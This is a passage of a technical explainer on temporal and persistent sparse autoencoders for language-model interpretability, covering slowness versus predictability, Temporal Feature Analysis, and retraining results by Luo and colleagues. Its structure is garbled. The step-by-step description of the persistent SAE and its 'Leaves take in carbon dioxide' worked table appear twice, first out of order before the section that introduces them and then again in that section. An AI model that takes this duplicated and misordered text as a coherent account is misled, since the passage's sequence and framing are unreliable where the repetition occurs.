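More surprisingly, the high-level group becomes rougher. Its score rises by 0.07, from the standard 0.09 to 0.16, which is worse than the 0.12 of a Matryoshka SAE with no slowness prior. This is probably because raw-step penalties favor rarely active features, which can still jump sharply when they switch on. The variant also explains 0.01 more variance, which is consistent with the penalty mostly leaving the dictionary to reconstruct with local features. Bhalla and colleagues don't report results for other penalty weights, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

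### Retraining by other groups

In July 2026, Luo and colleagues compared their persistent SAE with a temporal SAE they trained themselves. They used the same layers, dictionary size, sparsity and 20/80 split, and about half a billion activations from the Pile. The smoothness scores on Gemma match the original to two decimals, but the order of the groups is reversed on Pythia.

| | High-level group | Low-level group | Whole dictionary |
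| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.01 for each score, so noise is an unlikely explanation. They still describe the high-level features as smooth by design, which their Pythia result contradicts.

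The loss weights are an obvious possible cause. The formula in the original paper weights the two reconstruction losses equally, while Luo and colleagues gave 0.2 to the high-level loss and 0.8 to the loss for the whole dictionary. A lower weight puts less pressure on the high-level group to reconstruct activations by itself. The scores hint at such a shift. The score for the whole dictionary averages over all features that are active in a text, so it shows roughly what share of them belongs to each group. About 60% were high-level features in the original Pythia model, compared with about 30% in the retrained one.

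But the same weights left the order intact on Gemma, so they can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also used 0.2 and 0.8 when they trained a temporal SAE on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two groups are unlikely to have picked these numbers independently, and both may have taken them from the code that Bhalla and colleagues released. If so, the original models probably had these weights too. The printed formula is also unclear because it sums the reconstruction losses over the batch but averages the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues average both.

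Other differences could matter. Luo and colleagues used a version of Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated text, while Bhalla and colleagues name only Pythia-160M. Their training also differed in ways unrelated to the temporal loss, since a plain BatchTopK SAE on Gemma kept 92% of its features in use in one study and 66% in the other. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the codes, so the retrained high-level group might have larger or more variable strengths, which would raise its smoothness score without making its features shorter-lived. Computing the lag-one autocorrelation for each group would help settle this.

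It is also possible that the two Pythia columns were accidentally swapped in the table. The scores would then be 0.11 and 0.18, close to the original 0.09 and 0.17, and the share of high-level features would be about 70% instead of 30%. Nothing confirms this, but it would be easy to check.

Luo and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on those columns. Empirical persistence, which measures how long the activation stays elevated along a feature's direction, did not clearly separate the high-level group from the low-level group. This is only limited evidence against the contrastive loss, because the loss acts on the encoder and over a distance of one token, while empirical persistence depends on decoder directions and extends over hundreds of tokens. Still, whether a feature is in the high-level group is a poor guide to whether the language model's activation stays elevated along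 its direction.

Luo and colleagues also found weaker clustering by subject than the original paper reported. In their maps of MMLU tokens from Gemma, the high-level group separated European history but mixed the other four subjects. In one spliced sequence of four sentences, the group's codes were more similar within a subject than across subjects, by a gap of 0.14. The gap was 0.57 for the slow states of the persistent SAE, but those states are running averages over earlier tokens, and the token-by-token strengths they are computed from had a gap of only 0.03. Among codes that depend on a single activation, the temporal SAE therefore had the largest gap, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka codes had almost no gap.

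Wang and colleagues found similar results on context. They tested whether a passage's features could be used to find another passage from the same document when the two had few words in common. The temporal SAE placed the right passage among its top five candidates in 64.1% of cases, the best result among the SAEs trained on single tokens. An SAE trained to predict neighbouring passages reached 77.0%. The temporal SAE did badly at detecting where a reasoning text abandons one plan for another, a task that depends less on recognising the text. With cue words such as "wait" removed, it detected fewer than 5% of these places, as did plain BatchTopK. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that temporal crosscoders, which look for features across several positions, detect such backtracking better than existing methods.

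In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), other researchers use the temporal SAE to study how reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning. They chose it because reasoning unfolds over many tokens and they expect high-level features to stay stable across them. Results on Pythia conflict, so anyone who relies on that stability should measure it in the model they are studying.

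## Slow and predictable are different properties

Temporal SAEs rely on the assumption that neighbouring activations have something in common. *Priors in Time* makes a related assumption, that the preceding text accounts for much of each activation, and largely equates the predictable part of an activation with its slow part. Slowness and predictability often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

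A feature is predictable if the preceding text leaves little doubt about its next value, even if that value changes a lot from one token to the next. In program code, the tokens "print(total" are almost always followed by a closing bracket, so a "closing bracket" feature is highly predictable there even though it is active for only one token. The subject of a rambling conversation, by contrast, lasts for many tokens, but the next subject is hard to predict.

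Four artificial signals, each with zero mean and unit variance, show the range:

| Signal | Mean squared step | Share of variance that the past predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sine wave with a period of 100 tokens | 0.004 | 100% |
| Random drift with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Pure noise | 2 | 0% |
| Alternation between +1 and −1 | 4 | 100% |

The alternating signal is as fast as a signal can be and perfectly predictable, so predictability doesn't imply slowness. A slow signal's value is always predictable, because guessing that it will stay where it is gives an error equal to its mean squared step, which is small. But its changes can still be hard to predict. The best forecast of the drifting signal's next step is a small move towards the mean, which explains only 2.5% of the variance of the steps.

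Predictability also depends on what one predicts from. The bracket feature's last value was zero, which doesn't help predict the bracket, but other features do, such as one for an open function call. SFA and the smoothness score compare each feature only with its own past, so they miss this kind of predictability.

### Where the two coincide

For some data, looking for slow features and looking for predictable ones lead to the same features. *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis* (Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2020) states that if a time series is Gaussian and reversible, meaning that it has the same statistics when played backwards, then linear SFA maximises the information that its current output carries about the next input. *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* develops this link from the idea that sensory systems encode whatever helps predict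 their future input.

The link has a limit even for a single Gaussian signal. If its next value depends only on its current one, the information between them is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(1 - \rho_1^2\big)$$

where $\rho_1$ is the lag-one autocorrelation. The square removes the sign, so autocorrelations of 0.95 and −0.95 carry the same information. SFA ranks a signal with 0.95 among the slowest and one with −0.95 among the fastest. The two objectives give the same order only as long as the autocorrelations are positive.

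Wiskott's group at Ruhr University Bochum also developed a method that looks for predictability directly. *Predictable Feature Analysis* gives planning as the motive, since a system that chooses between actions needs features whose future it can estimate. Weghenkel and Wiskott (2018) compared slowness with predictability on real data and, according to Windolf and colleagues, found that several algorithms that favour predictability extracted features similar to those of SFA. Slowness is therefore a reasonable stand-in for predictability in many recordings. Text is a harder case because it is neither Gaussian nor reversible, and grammar makes many brief events predictable.

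### What whole activations have in common

*Priors in Time* uses three measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with texts from the Pile, as evidence that language model activations depend on their context. All three are measurements of whole activations, so they don't show how long any single feature persists.

One measurement estimates how many directions the activations at a given position occupy. It takes the activations $x_t$ and $x'_t$ at position $t$ of two different texts, and averages their squared cosine similarity over many pairs of texts:

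$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\big\langle \cos^2(x_t, x'_t) \big\rangle}$$

If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d(t)$ equals $k$. In both models, $d(t)$ rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

They conclude that later activations contain more concepts, but the rise in $d(t)$ doesn't show this. Suppose each text has one of 50 topics, and each activation is just the direction for its text's topic. Then $d(t)$ is 50, although every activation contains only one concept. The rise shows that activations from different texts become less alike as the texts go on, which would happen if each activation accumulated more information or if the texts grew more distinct. The calculation also doesn't subtract the average activation, so the cosines include whatever all activations share. If that shared component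 shrank with position, $d(t)$ would rise even if nothing else changed.

The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The pattern differed between positions in the text, so the activations are not stationary, meaning that their statistics change with position. For comparison, the researchers replaced the similarity at each lag with its average over all positions. This control is the same at every position by construction, so it illustrates stationarity but does not test for it.

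Up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the span of the 500 activations before it, which is the set of all their weighted sums, with positive or negative weights. For comparison, Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would contain $500/2304 \approx 22\%$ of the variance of a random vector. The span of 2,304 earlier activations would normally contain 100% of the variance, whatever the text was about.

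The true baseline is probably well above 22%, because activations don't vary equally in all directions. If half of their variance lay in 100 directions and the rest were spread evenly over the others, 500 activations from unrelated texts would capture about half of the variance. The 80% should therefore be compared with the share captured by the span of 500 activations from other documents, ideally at the same positions. *Priors in Time* plots a baseline beside its curves but doesn't define it, so it's uncertain how much of the 80% comes from shared context.

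The word "predict" is also misleading here. The projection uses $x_t$ itself to find the best weights, so it tests whether a weighted sum of earlier activations can approximate $x_t$, not whether $x_t$ could have been forecast from them. An activation at a closing bracket may be easy to approximate from those at earlier closing brackets, even if the bracket itself was hard to predict.

### Do SAEs assume independence?

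From these measurements *Priors in Time* builds a case against standard SAEs. An SAE's reconstruction error and its sparsity penalty are both sums over tokens, and one can read their total as the negative logarithm of a probability. The reconstruction error then stands for how well the codes explain the data, and the penalty $R$, with weight $\lambda$, stands for a prior over the codes. Writing $z_t$ for the SAE's code at token $t$, the prior is

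$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the prior treats the codes of different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. Activations are strongly correlated over time, so the paper concludes that SAEs misrepresent them.

The factorisation is correct for SAEs that penalise each token separately. BatchTopK needs an additional step, because the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of active features and so are not strictly independent. The proof replaces this limit with an equivalent penalty per active feature, which does factorise. With thousands of tokens in a batch, the difference hardly matters.

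The weak step is the one from the prior to the codes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid z_t)\, P(z_t)$$

The SAE's encoding also factorises, meaning that it computes each code from a single activation. Neighbouring codes will usually still be similar if their activations are. In the same way, a thermometer measures only the current temperature, but its hourly readings are correlated because temperatures an hour apart are usually similar.

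The factorised prior does not favour continuity. For 100 tokens with 20 active features each, the penalty is the same whether the same 20 features stay active throughout or every token activates 20 new ones, a total of 2,000. If a steady and a flickering explanation reconstruct the text equally well, the loss doesn't favour the steady one. This could matter a good deal, because many dictionaries do reconstruct about equally well. An SAE trained with this loss can still represent correlation, but whether it does is an empirical question.

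The paper also derives that the prior behind SAEs assumes the same number of active features at every position, which would conflict with the rising $d(t)$. Again, the codes don't have to match the prior. TopK does impose the same number on every token, but BatchTopK can give later tokens more features if they need them. A rising $d(t)$ doesn't establish that later tokens need more features.

Another proposition assumes that activations lie on a smooth surface. If the surface extends locally in more directions than the number of features the SAE may use at once, no fixed set of features can cover even a small patch of it, so points close together must activate different features. This explains how a smooth path could produce a flickering code, but the argument requires nearly perfect reconstruction. An SAE that tolerates some error can give every point in a small enough patch the same code.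 The proposition also depends on the number of directions in a patch, whereas $d(t)$ measures the spread of activations over all texts.

### Splitting an activation into predictable and novel parts

The researchers' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, models each activation as the sum of a part that the context supplies and a part that it doesn't:

$$x_t \approx D\,z_{p,t} + D\,z_{n,t}$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, $z_{p,t}$ the predictable code and $z_{n,t}$ the novel code. The method computes the predictable code with a layer of attention, similar to those in the language model. The current activation serves as the query, which determines how much weight each earlier token receives. The predictable code is then a weighted average of what the layer extracts from the earlier activations. The method subtracts $D\,z_{p,t}$ from $x_t$ and passes the remainder to an ordinary SAE, which produces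 the novel code:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D\,z_{p,t})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the TopK or BatchTopK rule. Training minimises the reconstruction error of the sum, and only the novel code has to be sparse.

Suppose each activation in the photosynthesis passage consists only of the strengths of "plant biology" and "capitalised first word", along perpendicular directions. The activations are (2.3, 0) at "energy", (1.9, 0) at the full stop after it, and (2.4, 3.0) at "Leaves". If attention weights the two earlier tokens equally and copies them unchanged, the predictable part at "Leaves" is (2.1, 0) and the remainder is (0.3, 3.0). If the novel code can use only one feature, it keeps "capitalised first word" at 3.0 and drops the small rise in "plant biology".

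The method still assumes independence, but now for the novel code, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't require the predictable code to be slow. For example, attention could retrieve the last closing bracket whenever a new one appears. Because the query is $x_t$ itself, the predictable code is what one can assemble from the past once the present is known, as with the projection onto 500 earlier tokens.

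The two codes used largely separate features. About 2,000 dictionary entries accounted for most of the predictable code, and about 8,000 for most of the novel code. Across a text, the predictable code varied along 20 to 30 effective directions and the novel code along about 400.

The split between the two parts depends on both training and the language model. The novel part learns faster at first, and the predictable part normally overtakes it later. On Llama, the novel part often took over again and made the predictable part useless, until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deeper layer of Llama, about four fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant. The researchers suggest that deep layers discard context to produce the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs might suit those layers well.

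### How slow the predictable code is

To test whether the predictable code is slow, the researchers split the activations on short children's stories into slow and fast oscillations, with about half of the signal in each. The boundary was a tenth of the highest possible frequency, or a period of 20 tokens. They compared the codes with each half using centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the same tokens are similar to each other in both representations.

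| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The method separated slow from fast quite cleanly, so in these stories predictable and slow largely coincide. The SAEs were more similar to the fast half, as expected of features for single words. Their similarity to the slow half was still far from zero, even though their prior treats tokens as independent.

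The predictable code has an advantage in this comparison because it is a weighted average over earlier tokens, which makes it slow almost regardless of the text. A running average of an SAE's codes would be a fairer baseline, but the table contains only codes for single tokens.

The same problem affects the test on story events. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt scene changes, most under 150 tokens long, and marked where each event began and ended. The researchers subtracted the average code and then compared the codes of pairs of tokens. Predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while SAE codes and novel codes showed low similarity in general. Clusters of predictable codes also matched the events, while clusters of SAE codes grouped tokens by word.

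However, tokens in the same event are also closer together. Suppose a story has five events of 30 tokens, and every token has a random code unrelated to the story. Averaging each code with the 19 before it gives an expected similarity of about 0.50 within events and 0.03 across them. Subtracting the average code lowers both but keeps the gap, so averaged noise would pass the test. Comparing within-event and cross-event pairs at equal distances would remove this effect. The attention weights formed blocks that roughly matched smaller parts of the events, which is some evidence that more than averaging is involved.

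### Misleading sentences and a walk on a grid

Another test uses garden-path sentences, which readers initially misread. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences, each with an unambiguous version such as "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence, the researchers averaged the codes separately over the subject, verb and object, then compared the three averages. They reasoned that a good code has to keep both interpretations open until the object appears, so the similarity between subject and verb should be about the same in both versions. The similarity between verb and object should be higher.

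The similarities of the predictable code barely changed between the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, while those of SAE codes and the novel code changed a lot. The researchers take this as a sign that the predictable code captures the correct structure. But a code that contains little information about individual words would give the same result, because replacing "old" with "sailors" would hardly affect it. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict from the code at "boat" whether "man" was a verb. In several sentences shown in full, clustering the predictable codes did link the words according to the correct reading.

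A test with a random walk separates predictability from slowness better. The researchers placed nine unrelated words on a 3 × 3 grid and moved at random between neighbouring squares for 500 tokens, writing down the word at each stop. Earlier work had found that a language model reading such a list comes to represent the grid in its activations. The grid stays the same throughout, but the current square changes at every token. If we colour the squares like a chessboard, the colour alternates at every step, like the last signal in the table at the start of this section, so it is perfectly predictable and changes as fast as possible.

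The predictable codes reproduced the grid clearly when plotted in two dimensions, while the novel and SAE codes did so only in part. The researchers also used the directions from the plot to replace the model's final activation with one for a different square. With the predictable code, the model's next-word predictions changed as the grid implies for four of the nine squares. The predictable code therefore held information that changes at every token. Attention could have found this information by looking up earlier occurrences of the current word, since each word occurs about 55 times in a walk of this length. The information is useful for describing the context, but a slowness prior would not favour it.

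### A large share of the length, a small share of the variance

Temporal Feature Analysis matched ordinary SAEs on reconstruction when both were trained on the same billion activations from Gemma. The columns for each part alone come from the same trained model.

| Text | Variance explained, BatchTopK SAE | Both parts together | Predictable part alone | Novel part alone | Predictable part's share of the norm |
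| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 76% |
| Web text | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 74% |

*Priors in Time* notes that the predictable part's share of the norm (the length of a vector), about 80%, agrees with the 80% that lay in the span of 500 earlier tokens. But the span figure is a share of variance, and the predictable part accounts for 11% to 17% of variance. Shares of norm and variance can differ this much because variance ignores whatever is the same at every token. If all activations contained the same large vector, a code for that vector alone would have most of the norm and explain no variance. That code would be perfectly predictable and perfectly slow but would carry no information about the text.

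The share of the norm may not be a share of the activation. The novel part alone has a normalised squared error of about 4. If the normalisation divides by the squared length of the activation, which fits the other reported figures, a reconstruction of all zeros would have an error of 1. An error of 4 would then mean that the predictable part is typically longer than the activation and that the novel part cancels some of it. In that case, the two codes would separate old information from new less cleanly than their names suggest.

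Equal reconstruction is also a modest result for a method that can use the entire preceding text. If the context supplied most of the variance, the novel code would have little left to reconstruct, and the two parts together should reconstruct better than an SAE that receives only $x_t$. Apparently, much of what the context supplies is easy for an ordinary SAE to reconstruct, because the language model has already copied it into the current activation.

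Luo and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained the method themselves, with the same dictionary size and number of training tokens as their other SAEs. On Gemma it explained 0.62 of the variance, compared with 0.73 for both BatchTopK and their own persistent SAE. The gap was smaller on Pythia-160M, at 0.91 against 0.93. They also put the added attention layer at about a billion parameters. Such a layer usually has four square matrices, which with 16,384 rows each would total 1.07 billion parameters. That is about 14 times as many as an ordinary SAE of this width has on Gemma, and over six times as many as the whole of Pythia-160M.

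Layer size may explain the conflict with the original results. Luo and colleagues used about half as many training tokens as the original work, and a larger layer probably needs more data. The predictable part also becomes dominant only late in training, so ending a run early would make the method look worse. The original dictionary seems to have been smaller as well, with about 10,000 entries. Luo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they aimed to compare methods on an equal training budget rather than get the best possible result from Temporal Feature Analysis. Training it on their setup until the error stops falling would show whether the limited training budget explains the gap on Gemma.

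At each token it does the following:

1. The encoder turns $x_t$ into strengths $a_t$, and BatchTopK keeps about 20 of them. Earlier tokens play no part in this step.
2. Each feature updates its state, $h_{j,t} = \lambda_j h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$.
3. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, $\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,h_t + b_{\text{dec}}$.

Training uses unbroken sequences of 256 tokens, because shuffled tokens would have no previous state to carry forward. All states start at zero. The factor $1-\lambda_j$ prevents a slow feature from accumulating excess strength. If a feature receives the same strength at every token, its state settles at that strength, whatever its coefficient.

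This example uses the sentence "Leaves take in carbon dioxide" from the photosynthesis passage, with a fast feature "capitalised first word" ($\lambda = 0.1$) and a slow feature "plant biology" ($\lambda = 0.8$). The strengths are invented and the states start at zero.

| | Leaves | take | in | carbon | dioxide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast feature, strength $a$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
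| Fast feature, state $h$ | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow feature, strength $a$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow feature, state $h$ | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 1.77 |

The fast feature behaves almost like one in an ordinary SAE. The slow feature still contributes 0.51 at "in", where its strength is zero, so the reconstruction still contains some plant biology. But the slow feature responds weakly at "Leaves", where it would need a strength of 20 to reach a state of 4.

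## How long individual features persist

*Priors in Time* measured whole activations, while Luo and colleagues examined single features of ordinary SAEs, trained without a temporal prior. The signal along a feature's direction can last from a few tokens to hundreds. In their persistent SAE, where each feature learns how much of its state to keep, most features were fast and a minority were slow. The activation often stays raised along a feature's direction after the feature goes silent, though the amount varies a lot between models.

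### Natural documents and joined sentences

Luo and colleagues computed the empirical persistence $R_j(\tau)$, the share of the rise along a feature's direction that remains $\tau$ tokens later. They used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with documents from the Pile. These are the medians over features on Pythia:

| SAE | Lag 1 | Lag 64 | Lag 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
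| BatchTopK | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

On Gemma, 0.04 and 0.03 remained at lag 512. The decay roughly follows a power law,

$$R_j(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.32$$

so each doubling of the distance removes about a fifth of what is left. An exponential decay that also began at 0.62 would be practically zero after 25 tokens. The fit rests on eight lags and only on positive values, so it describes the shape of the curve and says little about the cause. Individual features differ widely. Some stay raised over short distances and have faded by lag 32, while others are still well above average at lag 128.

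Luo and colleagues built control texts by joining intact sentences so that neighbouring sentences always came from different documents. The exponent for these texts was 0.87 to 0.92, so the curve loses almost half its value each time the lag doubles. Between lag 1 and lag 64, a curve with exponent 0.32 falls to 26% of its initial value, and one with exponent 0.9 falls to about 2%.

A direction could stay elevated simply because words in the same phrase resemble each other. A language model might also leave traces of old features in later activations because attention can still reach the earlier tokens. The control, which joins unrelated sentences, preserves both effects. If a signal persisted only because the model had already written it into its activations, it would last just as long after a switch to an unrelated sentence. It fades much faster there, so its persistence depends on the document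 continuing.

This doesn't show whether the model carries the signal forward or recreates it whenever the subject comes up again. The measure also subtracts an average over all documents, so anything constant within a document counts as persistence, such as its language or whether it is program code. The Pythia medians for BatchTopK show slight signs of such a constant part, because they fall with an exponent of about 0.32 up to lag 64 but only 0.25 from lag 64 to 512.

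### Less than one per cent of the error

Luo and colleagues then asked whether earlier activity helps to reconstruct later activations. They kept each trained SAE fixed and added a correction from the features that were active $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\big(w_\tau \odot f(x_{t-\tau})\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so each feature has a single weight that sets how much of its earlier strength to add back along its own direction. They fitted the weights on about 200 documents, then measured how much of the SAE's reconstruction error the correction removed on about 100 others.

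| Model and SAE | Error removed, lag 1 | Error removed, lag 32 | Mean weight, lag 1 | Positive weights, lag 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.068 | 76% |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% | 0.087 | 91% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | about 0.4% | about 0 | 0.068 | 80% |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | about 0.4% | about 0 | 0.091 | 82% |

Most features have a positive weight, so activity at one token predicts slightly more activity at the next. The percentages are relative to the error that the SAE leaves, which for BatchTopK is about 7% of the variance on Pythia and 27% on Gemma. The correction therefore recovers only roughly a thousandth of the total variance or less.

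The control here is weaker than the one for empirical persistence. Luo and colleagues refitted the weights with earlier activity from the joined sentences, while the activations to reconstruct still came from natural documents. The earlier activity was therefore unrelated to those activations, even over the span of a phrase, and the correction made reconstruction slightly worse. So the gain requires the real preceding text, but perhaps only the last few words. The 0.22% at lag 32 on Pythia is better evidence that the dependence extends further back.

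A long tail of persistence is compatible with such a small gain, mainly because the SAE already receives $x_t$. If $x_t$ still has a large component along a topic's direction, the encoder can activate the topic's feature again, and the ordinary reconstruction includes it. Earlier activity can only supply what the SAE missed, such as a component too small for the feature to pass its threshold.

The two measures also differ in that empirical persistence is a ratio of averages, whereas the gain is a reduction in squared error. If a feature's earlier strength has a correlation of $r$ with the missing part of the activation along its direction, the best possible weight reduces the squared error along that direction by a fraction $r^2$. A correlation of 0.1 therefore gives a 1% reduction.

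The correction can remove only a small part of the error, because only about 20 features were active at the earlier token and it can move the reconstruction only along their roughly 20 directions. If the error were equally large in every dimension, removing all of it along those directions would reduce the total by only $20/768 \approx 2.6\%$ on Pythia and $20/2304 \approx 0.9\%$ on Gemma. Real errors are surely less even, so these are rough estimates, but 0.4% on Gemma looks less negligible next to 0.9%.

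Luo and colleagues also tried a wider correction, in which each earlier feature could add back the directions of eight other features in addition to its own. Features whose directions were closest to the earlier feature's helped most. Features that tend to be active within 16 tokens of the earlier one helped only slightly more than random features whose directions overlapped with it equally. Earlier features therefore improve reconstruction mostly along their own directions or directions close to them.

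### The persistent SAE, step by step

The persistent SAE gives every feature a memory. At each token it does the following:

1. The encoder turns $x_t$ into strengths $a_t$, and BatchTopK keeps about 20 of them. Earlier tokens play no part in this step.
2. Each feature updates its state, $h_{j,t} = \lambda_j h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$.
3. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, $\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,h_t + b_{\text{dec}}$.

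Training uses unbroken sequences of 256 tokens, because shuffled tokens would have no previous state to carry forward. All states start at zero. The factor $1-\lambda_j$ keeps a slow feature from accumulating strength, so a feature that receives the same strength at every token has a state that converges to that strength, whatever its coefficient.

This example uses the sentence "Leaves take in carbon dioxide" from the photosynthesis passage, with a fast feature, "capitalised first word" ($\lambda = 0.1$), and a slow feature, "plant biology" ($\lambda = 0.8$). The strengths are invented, and the states start at zero.

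| | Leaves | take | in | carbon | dioxide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast feature, strength $a$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast feature, state $h$ | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow feature, strength $a$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow feature, state $h$ | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 1.77 |

The fast feature behaves almost like one in an ordinary SAE. The slow feature still contributes 0.51 at "in", where its strength is zero, but it responds weakly at "Leaves", where it would need a strength of 20 to reach a state of 4.

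Nothing in the loss rewards slowness. The coefficients change only to reduce the reconstruction error, and the derivative of the update shows how:

$$\frac{\partial h_{j,t}}{\partial \lambda_j} = h_{j,t-1} - a_{j,t} + \lambda_j\,\frac{\partial h_{j,t-1}}{\partial \lambda_j}$$

When a feature has just stopped firing, $a_{j,t}$ is zero and a larger coefficient gives a larger state. Training raises the coefficient if the reconstruction at such tokens falls short along the feature's direction, and lowers it if the leftover state makes the reconstruction overshoot.

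Because the sparsity rule applies only to the new strengths, the states are far from sparse. On average, 476 of them are above zero at a token on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, against about 22 new strengths. One might suspect that the method reconstructs well only because its decoder can use so many entries. Luo and colleagues checked this by letting the decoder read only the largest ones:

| Model and SAE | Variance explained, 20 largest | 40 largest | All |
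| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, persistent | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Gemma, persistent | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

Most of the states are small leftovers that hardly matter. The memory barely improves reconstruction on Pythia and doesn't improve it on Gemma, which is consistent with the tiny gain from the correction on ordinary SAEs.

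### Most coefficients are small

On Pythia-160M, the median coefficient is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile is about 0.44, so about 95% of the features lose more than half of their state at every token.

When all 16,384 features shared one coefficient, it settled at 0.04. With one coefficient for each of ten arbitrary blocks of the dictionary, the median was already close to 0.13. The features in a block had nothing in common at the start, so they presumably adapted to their block's coefficient during training. Using more coefficients mainly lengthened the upper tail. The 95th percentile rose from 0.18 with 100 coefficients to 0.44 with one per feature.

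Imposing a fixed amount of memory on features trained without it makes the SAE's reconstructions worse. Luo and colleagues replaced the feature strengths in the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma with running averages. With a coefficient of 0.5 for every feature, the variance explained fell from 0.73 to 0.58, or to 0.66 after they refitted the decoder. With 0.9, it fell to 0.25, or to 0.33 after refitting. When each feature could learn its own coefficient, the variance explained stayed at 0.73, no better than without memory.

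The distribution of coefficients is fairly stable. Five ways of initialising the coefficients gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. The median was 0.122 and the 95th percentile 0.394 with training sequences of 32 tokens, compared with 0.151 and 0.502 with sequences of 512 tokens.

Raising the starting value from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the mean coefficient slightly, from 0.162 to 0.182. Features that never activate might explain this, because training doesn't change their coefficients. If 2.5% of the dictionary kept its starting value, the mean would shift by $0.025 \times 0.8 = 0.02$. About 4% of the Pythia dictionary was inactive in evaluation. With the usual starting value of 0.5, such features would rank among the slowest 5%, so the upper tail may be smaller once they are excluded.

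However, an earlier version of the paper reported that about half of the total state on Pythia came from the carried term $\lambda_j h_{j,t-1}$. Over a long text, this share is roughly the average coefficient, weighted by each feature's total strength. This weighted average of about 0.5 is well above the median coefficient of 0.13, so the slower features contribute more to the state than their number suggests, because they are stronger or active more often.

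Luo and colleagues give five examples of the slowest 1% of Pythia features, but three of them have coefficients of only 0.37 to 0.38. Since 5% of the dictionary lies above 0.44, those three can't belong to the slowest 1%. The earlier version of their paper lists the same five features, with the same coefficients, as examples of the slowest 10%, which is plausible. They seem to have changed the label without replacing the examples. The error probably affects only the examples, because the quantitative results on slow features use the 164 features with the largest coefficients.

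### What a coefficient measures

A median of 0.13 does not measure how long the language model retains information. The direction of the median BatchTopK feature on Pythia still has 62% of its rise after one token and 10% after 512, and no single coefficient can produce both figures. A coefficient of 0.62 would leave almost nothing after 512 tokens. Leaving 10% at that point would take a coefficient of about 0.995, which would leave 99.5% after one token.

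The coefficient measures only how useful it is to remember a feature when the encoder also has the current activation. If a topic is visible in every activation, the encoder can detect it each time without remembering it, so a small coefficient is weak evidence that the underlying signal is short-lived.

The coefficients work better as a ranking. Luo and colleagues sorted features into fifths by coefficient and found that, on both models, the fifths were in the same order by empirical persistence.

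### Larger models, larger coefficients

Luo and colleagues trained persistent SAEs on ten language models: seven Pythia models, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, the median coefficient rose from 0.125 to 0.338 and the 95th percentile from 0.445 to 0.622. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between parameter count and median coefficient was 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to track long-range dependencies and use more features to do so, but they did not test this.

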